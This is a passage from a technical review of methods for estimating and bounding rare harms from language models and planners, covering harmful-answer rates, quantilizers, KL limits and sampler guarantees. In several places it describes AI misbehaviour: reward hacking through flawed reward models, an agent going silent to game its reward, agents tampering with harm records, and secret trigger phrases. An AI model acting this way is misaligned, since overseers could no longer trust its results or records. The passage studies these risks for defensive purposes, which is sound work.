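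So far, the evidence for such methods comes from small or untrained networks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied multilevel splitting to the activations of small transformers like those of Wu and Hilton. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better than activation extrapolation on two models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that calculating the expected output without samples can be more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights.

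Parulekar and Liu also point out a flaw in Wu and Hilton's evaluation. Importance sampling often found no triggering prompt and returned zero, but Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Someone checking a new model wouldn't have those probabilities, so they couldn't make this adjustment and would often get an estimate of zero.

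### Harmful answers from larger models

For larger models, randomness in the answers matters as well as the choice of prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next token, and the share that produced at least one harmful answer among 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

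| Model | Likeliest tokens | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale the figures are reliable only if it flagged harmless answers extremely rarely. If it flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

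To avoid drawing 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often. To create this version, they compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the activations while the model writes. Each harmful answer gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability under the original model and q is its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the average weight over all answers, with harmless ones counting as zero.

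If harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 2 under the altered one, each harmful answer sampled from the altered model counts as 0.0002 on average, and the average over all samples is again 1 in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers.

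The altered model must produce every important kind of harmful answer. Suppose one kind has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and another 9 in 100,000. If the altered model produces only the first, the estimate settles at a tenth of the true risk, and the error can't be detected from the samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can occur even when the altered model produces many more harmful answers than the original. If the altered model occasionally produces the second kind, those answers get huge weights, which make the estimate unstable.

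Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the original model's probabilities into the altered model's at every token. This keeps the weights finite, but they can still be large. If the original model has a 10% share, the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach 10^100. Choosing one of the two models at random to generate the whole answer, with a 10% chance of choosing the original, would cap every weight at 10.

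Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling from the original model but shifting more of the samples to partial answers that look likely to become harmful. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry.

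### Forecasting from a small test

A risk estimate for a few hundred requests says little about the worst request among millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer and extrapolate the top of the distribution. For each request's probability p, they compute

ψ = −log(−log p)

They plot the ten highest values of ψ against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it.

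Suppose the worst of 100 requests typically has a probability p of harm of 1 in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in a million. The tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

In tests with dangerous chemical and biological instructions, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values of ψ. Most of these tests used the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword as a proxy, because the researchers could compute it without sampling.

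The forecast assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones, and that the worst requests are more extreme versions of those in the test. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude. A secret phrase that unlocks harmful behaviour would violate the second assumption, and a line fitted to ordinary requests would not predict its effect.

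### Adding safety costs to the planner's objective

LeCun proposes building safety into the planner. It would minimise a task cost plus guardrail costs, which are high for predicted states that violate a safety rule. The best argument for this design is that safety affects the choice of action from the start, rather than depending on a later check. Engineers can also add a rule without retraining the world model. As long as the planner acts only by minimising this objective, a user cannot turn the guardrails off just by giving it instructions.

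A test in autonomous driving shows why reaching the goal isn't enough. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a latent predictor on driving videos. The planner's goal was the image that the car's camera had actually recorded four seconds later. The planner compared 256 possible trajectories and chose the one whose predicted end state was closest to that image in latent space, with no penalty for unsafe trajectories.

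The benchmark score for each scene is a weighted average of driving qualities such as progress and lane keeping, multiplied by four safety terms. These cover collisions where the car is at fault, staying in the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. Across 12,146 scenes, the planner scored 84.1 without the safety terms and 67.3 with them. Most of the loss came from leaving the drivable area, since the planner averaged 82.0 out of 100 for staying in it and 95.2 for avoiding collisions.

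More accurate planning didn't reliably fix this. In one comparison, training on longer predictions reduced the average distance to the goal from 6.3 to 4.5 metres, but the drivable-area score fell from 82.4 to 80.9. Increasing the number of trajectories from 256 to 8,192 raised the overall score with safety terms to 72.9 and the drivable-area score to 86.0. That still left a large gap, and planning time rose from 0.8 to 18.2 seconds per scene.

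These results show the need for safety costs, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether adding them would work. A cost on the drivable area seems promising, since a map and a planned trajectory may be enough to compute it. Costs that depend on chance events are harder to compute. If the model predicts a single future for the courier's shortcut, it will probably predict an on-time or late arrival, which makes the collision cost zero despite the 20% risk.

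Adding a guardrail cost to the energy of each possible outcome doesn't help either, because the planner then plans as if the collision won't happen. The cost has to apply to the action's probability of harm. For example, a limit of 0.5% would allow the main road and rule out the shortcut. But calculating that probability requires the same ratio of sums as before, so guardrail costs use a risk estimate but don't provide one.

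The search may also find errors in the guardrails, just as it finds errors in the world model. If a learned cost function wrongly rates some dangerous states as safe, the planner may choose a plan that passes through them because it is an efficient way to reach the goal.

### The most dangerous plausible theory

Even an exact ratio gives only the risk according to one model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider many theories of the world and base the decision on a dangerous one that still fits the data. They compare this to following the most worried member of a committee when nobody knows which member is right about a risk, which is safe as long as the right member is on the committee.

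The method ranks theories by posterior probability to decide which are plausible enough to count. A theory is in the plausible set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The risk estimate is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns.

Suppose four theories about a bridge have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and put the risk of collapse at 0.1%, 1%, 20% and 90%. The average risk, weighted by the posterior, is 3.8%. The cautious estimate depends strongly on α:

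| α | Theories in the set | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | First two | 1% |
| 0.05 | First three | 20% |
| 0.01 | All four | 90% |

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true risk. This holds even if the data change over time or depend on the agent's actions. But if the true theory had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, 95% confidence would require an α below 0.00005, and many far-fetched theories could then block an action.

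They prove a simpler result for independent data from a fixed distribution. The rule chooses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. In the bridge example, this is the fourth theory, with a product of 0.018. With enough data, the chosen theory's risk is at least as high as the true risk, but the proof doesn't show how much data is enough.

Neither rule needs the posterior's partition function, so an agent with a score-only posterior can search for dangerous theories instead of sampling them. But if the search misses a dangerous theory, the estimate is too low. The agent also needs the probability of harm under each theory, which may be hard to estimate.

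Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a game with ten options, in which a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. With a small α, the agent rarely died but also earned little reward, because the check rejected almost everything. With a large α, the check usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions, and the agent often died. Values in between performed about as well as the ordinary posterior average. The game had only 1,024 possible theories, few enough to score them all, so the experiment shows how caution reduces reward but not whether the search would work in a realistic setting.

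The approach is attractive mainly because it allows for uncertainty about how the world works and about what counts as harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Probabilistic Methods* includes both Bayesian systems of this kind and rare-event estimation in its research agenda. Bengio and colleagues suggest training networks to propose theories quickly, and list the effect of those networks' errors as an open problem. The agent making proposals might also learn to find actions whose danger the check underestimates.

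An agent could also tamper with the record of harm. The data could mean "harm has occurred" or "someone has recorded harm". These two theories make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so the data cannot show which is correct. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the plausible set until the first false record. If tampering itself counts as harm under the first theory, the check can reject the action that would produce that record.

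## Choosing a sampler by the safety property it must keep

Approximate samples can be good enough to limit the risk of harm but useless for estimating it. Suppose a planner should choose equally often from two groups of acceptable plans, but its sampler draws from one group in the right proportions and never reaches the other. Each plan it produces is then twice as likely as it should be, so a risk of harm that should be 1 in 10,000 is at most 2 in 10,000. But if someone estimates a risk from the same samples and all the harm lies in the missing group, the estimate will be zero.

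A planner's safety argument may depend on any of four properties, and each tolerates a different kind of error. In the table below, the target is the distribution the planner should sample from, and the output is the one it actually samples from.

| Property | Error measure that protects it |
|---|---|
| Staying close to a trusted reference | Largest ratio of output to reference; KL(output, reference) is weaker |
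| Keeping rare harms rare | Largest ratio of output to target |
| Keeping uncertainty honest | Total variation distance, for events that are not rare |
| Keeping several acceptable plans in play | Largest ratio of target to output |

Honest uncertainty means that the samples match the model's own probabilities, whether or not the model is right. If the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the model's is 0.01, the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between them. An interval that should contain the courier's arrival time in 90% of cases will therefore contain it in 89% to 91%. A sampler with this error also can't drop a set of plans whose combined probability is above 1%. But one percentage point is a hundred times as large as a risk of 1 in 10,000, so this bound is too loose for estimating a risk that small.

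### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer shows why this matters. A quantilizer ranks actions by their score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal version. If D(a) is the trusted probability of action a, the quantilizer chooses a with probability at most D(a)/q. Adding this up over all harmful actions gives

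P(harm) ≤ D(harm)/q

With q = 0.01 and a base harm rate of one in a million, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. This holds even if the score ranks every harmful action at the top.

Among all strategies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference model, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score. Best-of-100 has the same cap of 100 as a 0.01-quantilizer. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives that best-of-N gives the reference model's quantile u a weight of N·u^(N−1), which never exceeds N. Although 37% of the plans chosen by best-of-100 fall below the top 1%, the method doesn't require an estimate of where the top 1% begins. A quantilizer that estimates this threshold from 10,000 drafts will typically admit between 0.9% and 1.1% of plans, so its cap will be around 91 to 111.

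Adding a familiarity term to the score doesn't have the same effect. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent that maximises the score plus λ log D(a) usually settles on one action. If that action has a hidden flaw, the agent runs into it every time.

The limit on the probability of harm always holds, but a guarantee about overall performance needs further assumptions. Carey writes true performance as the score plus a hidden term. If the hidden term is never positive and lowers the trusted distribution's average performance by k, it lowers the quantilizer's by at most k/q. When hidden losses have a known limit, either full optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. When hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee, because the trusted distribution's rare large gains may offset its large losses, and a quantilizer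 might keep the losses and drop the gains.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing a decision can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and these caps multiply across decisions. If an agent quantilizes ten successive decisions at q = 0.01, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 100^10 times as likely. A planner should therefore quantilize whole plans rather than single steps.

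### How sampling errors weaken the limit

Suppose the exact quantilizer has a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and the planner approximates it. The table shows how high the planner's harm rate can go under various limits on the approximation error.

| Limit on the sampler's error | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|
| No error | 1 in 10,000 |
| Output at most twice the target at every point | 2 in 10,000 |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 at most log 2 | 5 in 10,000 |
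| Chi-squared divergence at most 0.01 | 11 in 10,000 |
| KL(output, target) at most 0.01 | 38 in 10,000 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.01 | 101 in 10,000 |
| KL(target, output) at most 0.01 | 105 in 10,000 |

The sampler in the total variation row works perfectly 99% of the time and returns a harmful plan the other 1%. A bound on the ratio of output probability to target probability rules this out. If every plan's output probability is at most c times its target probability, the same is true of any set of plans, including the harmful ones.

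Rényi divergences range from KL divergence at order 1 to the logarithm of the largest ratio of output to target in the limit of infinite order. Order 2 corresponds to the chi-squared divergence. They average a power of the ratio, and higher orders put more weight on outcomes that the sampler overproduces. *Algorithmic warm starts for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the divergence never falls as the order rises.

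Cryptographers have the same problem, because they must show that forging a signature stays improbable when the signing software samples imperfectly. *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography* (Bai, Langlois and colleagues) therefore replaces total variation distance with Rényi divergence. Total variation distance helps only if it is smaller than the probability being bounded, whereas a ratio bound remains useful even when the ratio is large. The paper also shows why a finite order can be the better choice. If two Gaussians have the same spread but slightly different centres, the largest ratio between their densities is infinite, while their finite-order divergences stay small. Ling, Luzzi and Yan (2025) still describe additive distance as limiting when a proof must preserve probabilities.

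Privacy research has the strictest requirement. Pure differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, so its samplers need a bound on the ratio between their probabilities and the target's. *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2021) gives an example where a small total variation distance is not enough. The target is uniform between 0 and 1, but the sampler puts an extra probability of δ on an interval of width δe^(−1/δ). With δ = 0.01, the interval should receive about 4 samples in 10^46, but it receives about one in a hundred.

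### What a ratio bound costs

Theorists usually measure how Markov chains converge in total variation distance. For reversible chains, such as Metropolis–Hastings, they can also bound the chi-squared divergence, as *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) explains. It is harder to bound the largest ratio of the sampler's probability to the target's. One way is to prove uniform ergodicity, meaning that the chain converges at the same rate from every starting point, but *Rényi-infinity constrained sampling with d^3 membership queries* (2024) describes this as difficult.

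The known guarantees for a ratio bound can also require far more computation than those for total variation distance. Hit-and-run is a standard chain for sampling inside a convex region. *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions over Polytopes via a Soft-Threshold Dikin Walk* (2022) reports that the bound on hit-and-run's running time grows roughly as d^4.5 in d dimensions for total variation distance and at least as d^9.5 for a ratio bound. In 50 dimensions, the extra factor of d^5 is about 300 million. These are worst-case bounds, so the real difference may be smaller.

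Mangoubi and Vishnoi found a method that needs less computation for log-concave targets on a convex region. It takes a sample with a very small total variation error, moves it a short random distance, rescales it slightly, and rejects it if it lands outside the region. The random move spreads any spike in the sampler's density over a wider area, which limits the ratio of that density to the target's. This relies on the log density changing only gradually, so it wouldn't work for a verifier that passes one schedule and fails a neighbouring one.

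A total variation bound can still protect against rare harms if the error is well below the harm rate. Some samplers can achieve this with moderate computation. Rohatgi and colleagues' theorem for VGB gives a number of moves that grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the total variation distance. Reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million roughly triples the number of moves, and at the smaller δ the harm rate in the table rises from 100 to at most 101 in a million. The theorem assumes an exact final score and process scores within a constant factor of the truth. Without such a theorem, an engineer would have to verify an error of one in a million by experiment, which is seldom possible.

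### Staying close to a trusted reference

Many training methods limit a model's KL divergence from a reference instead of capping the ratio. The two limits differ greatly for rare events. A cap of 100 implies a KL divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, but the converse is false. With a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, a policy can cause a harm 38% of the time even if the reference causes it one time in a million.

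Even a tiny KL limit leaves room to exploit errors in the reward model. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), raising an event's probability from q to α adds about α·log(α/q) to the KL divergence. Going from one in a million to one in a thousand therefore adds less than 0.007 nats. If the reward model overrates that event by 10,000 points, the average reward rises by about 10 with no real improvement. The paper proves that when reward errors are heavy-tailed (extreme errors are not very rare), a policy can get unlimited reward this way with a KL divergence near zero.

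Their experiments were more reassuring. The scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, using the best adversarial text they found 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A bounded reward also rules out the extreme case, though it doesn't prevent milder exploitation.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting total variation distance is worse than limiting KL divergence. The best strategy under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, which are the actions one should trust least if the reward is wrong. A KL limit at least rules out actions the reference never takes.

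In practice, the reference is often a model that imitates trusted people, and a small KL divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small one from the people. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the person. Bounds on probability ratios do carry over, because they multiply. If the policy's probabilities are at most 100 times the imitator's, and the imitator's are at most twice the person's, then the policy's are at most 200 times the person's. But the imitator in this example has no such bound, because it gives positive probability to something the person never does.

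Cohen and colleagues tested KL limits using the language model Mixtral as the reference. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. It used most of this allowance early to switch to saying nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks. Another language model preferred the original Mixtral's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%. The evidence is limited because there were only a few training runs, but the mechanism is clear. A limit of 10 nats is loose enough for an agent to make a behaviour certain if the reference shows it once in 22,000 conversations.

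Their proposed remedy is a cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory of the trusted person assigns to it. As in the test for a dangerous bridge, a theory is plausible if it has enough posterior probability. If one plausible theory gives an action 5% and another gives it 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the true theory is in the plausible set, staying close to this imitator also means staying close to the person. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute the imitator for a large model.

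### What each remedy preserves

The next table compares the main remedies. "Not known" means that the theorems and experiments discussed so far don't settle the question.

| Remedy | Close to the reference | Rare harms stay rare | Honest probabilities | Several plans survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Yes: KL at most log(1/acceptance rate) (theorem) | Yes: ratio at most 1/acceptance rate (theorem) | Yes, for the target (theorem) | Yes, in the target's proportions (theorem) |
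| Best-of-N | Yes: KL at most log N − (N−1)/N (theorem) | Yes: ratio at most N (theorem) | No: favours high scores (theorem) | Fewer as N grows (theorem) |
| Markov chains | For some single-mode targets (theorem) | With a tiny total variation error, or a ratio bound for some log-concave targets (theorem) | Yes, after convergence (theorem) | Yes, after convergence (theorem); trapped chains lose modes |
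| Sequential Monte Carlo | Weak: KL at most log N per round (theorem) | Weak: ratio at most N per round (theorem) | As N grows (theorem); not known for a given N | Not known for a given N |
| Trained samplers | Not known | Not known | Often wrong proportions (experiment) | Often drop modes (experiment) |
| Plain optimisation | No (theorem) | No (theorem) | No: one plan has no frequencies | No: returns one plan |

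The limit for rejection sampling holds however wrong the score is, provided the proposals come from the reference model. If the sampler accepts plan x with probability a(x), and accepts a share A of all proposals, it returns x with probability

reference(x) · a(x)/A ≤ reference(x)/A

A sampler that accepts one draft in 100 makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was before rejection. The planner can monitor this limit while it runs by counting rejections.

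Best-of-N makes any output at most N times as likely as it was under the model being sampled, so it is the easiest method to defend when rare harms are the main concern. It also sacrifices little of the average score. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in an idealised limit of long outputs, best-of-N comes close to the best policy with the same KL divergence.

In each round of sequential Monte Carlo with N partial drafts, a particular next token becomes at most N times as likely, because at most N drafts can receive it. In the worst case, the intermediate scores favour a harmful draft in every round and these factors multiply, as they do for repeated quantilization. With 1,000 drafts and 100 rounds, the limit is 1,000^100, which gives no protection. Resampling only a few times keeps the limit lower.

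When VGB's process scores are accurate only on average, its theorem ensures, at least in principle, that the sampler can still produce several different plans, but it barely limits how often those plans are harmful. With 100 steps and 10% errors, the sampler could satisfy the theorem and still produce harmful drafts more than 99.99% of the time.

Carey's experiments partly test trained samplers. He trained networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations in three simple games, each with a flawed score. All three ordinary optimisers exploited the flaw, and the quantilizers had better true performance. But the quantilizers did clearly better than plain imitation in only one game, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. Carey warns that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and that a trained approximation may do worse. The experiments measured average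 performance, so they don't show whether rare harms stayed rare.

### Does changing the sampler change behaviour?

The clearest recent evidence concerns reward hacking. In the 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Khalaf and colleagues, choosing more cautiously among the same model's drafts reduced the damage from flawed verifiers. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in simulated molecule design. A small language model proposed sequences and then trained on feedback about them. With no limit on how much the model could change, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. Capping how far each new version could depart from a safe earlier one kept violations near the level the researchers chose. Loose caps, which tolerated violations in more than 60% of proposals, even slightly improved the best design, probably because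 the model wasted fewer trials. Because violations were common in this experiment, it is weak evidence about one-in-a-million harms.

The effect on diversity depends on the task. Karan and Du reported in 2025 that power sampling gave more varied answers than a model trained with reinforcement learning. In the test-case experiment of Rohatgi and colleagues, VGB's outputs were about as varied as those of step-by-step sampling (37.4% distinct for VGB and 37.0% for step-by-step sampling).

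The main evidence on refusals is a 2026 comparison by Angell and colleagues of a model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones. The comparison changes both the sampler and the number of attempts, so it can't show how much the sampler matters for a single answer.

The evidence on honesty is even more indirect. Prinster and colleagues split a model's medical answers into claims and removed those with low confidence scores, choosing the cut-off to keep the expected share of false claims among the rest below a set level. They kept at least as many true claims as other methods did. This makes the final answer more reliable, but it edits the text after sampling. A direct test of refusals or honesty would change only the sampler and keep the model, the prompts and the number of answers fixed.

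### Accepting a sampler

Suppose the courier company has a reference model whose plans are harmful once in a million, and wants a sampler that finds better ones. It could decide whether to accept a sampler as follows:

1. State the property as a number, such as "at most 2 harmful plans in 10,000".
2. Choose an error measure that protects it. Here, no plan may be more than 200 times as likely as under the reference model.
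3. Test the sampler on cases small enough to enumerate.
4. Choose the sampler's settings using data from the reference model, starting with the most cautious.
5. Decide in advance what the planner will do if a diagnostic fails.

The test cases small enough to enumerate should include a planted harm, which is a plan that the reference model rarely produces and the verifier wrongly rates highest. For a Markov chain with 1,000 possible outcomes, the engineer can write the transition probabilities as a matrix and raise it to the power of the number of steps. This gives the exact output distribution, and so the ratio of the sampler's probability to the true probability for every outcome. For other samplers, the engineer has to estimate these ratios by counting draws. A plan with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 should appear about 10 times in 100,000 draws, and a sampler that doubles its probability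 will produce it about 20 times. The engineer should compare ratios at several problem sizes, because modes become harder to reach as problems grow.

Prinster and colleagues provide a method for the fourth step. If π₀ is the safe policy and π the optimised one, they use a policy proportional to

min(π(x), β · π₀(x))

A small β keeps the result close to the safe policy, and a large one allows more optimisation. The procedure starts with a small β and increases it, stopping at the first setting whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. Each estimate comes from reweighting recorded outcomes of the safe policy and adding an allowance for the next, unseen outcome. The order matters because trying every setting and keeping the largest β that looks safe would favour settings whose risk the data happen to understate.

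To sample from this policy, the planner draws a plan from π₀ and accepts it with probability min(1, π(x)/(β·π₀(x))). In a single situation, an unnormalised weight exp(−E(x)) can replace π(x), since the unknown Z only rescales β. But the published guarantee assumes that the policies' probabilities are known, and it covers the average risk across situations, not the risk in each one. With weights of up to 100, certifying a risk of 1 in 10,000 also takes about a million recorded outcomes, even if none of them is harmful.

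In live use, the acceptance rate is a natural diagnostic for rejection sampling. The company's cap of 200 requires a rate of at least 0.5%. If the rate falls to 0.2%, the cap rises to 500 and the possible harm rate rises to 5 in 10,000. For a Markov chain, the diagnostic could be disagreement between chains or between two estimates of Z.

When a diagnostic fails, the planner can ask a person or return an ordinary draft from the reference model, whose risk is one in a million. It shouldn't rerun the sampler until the diagnostic passes, because that discards runs with visible faults and keeps those whose faults stayed hidden. If the company was using the samples to estimate a risk, an ordinary draft can't replace the missing estimate, so the planner should treat the action as unsafe until it has other evidence.
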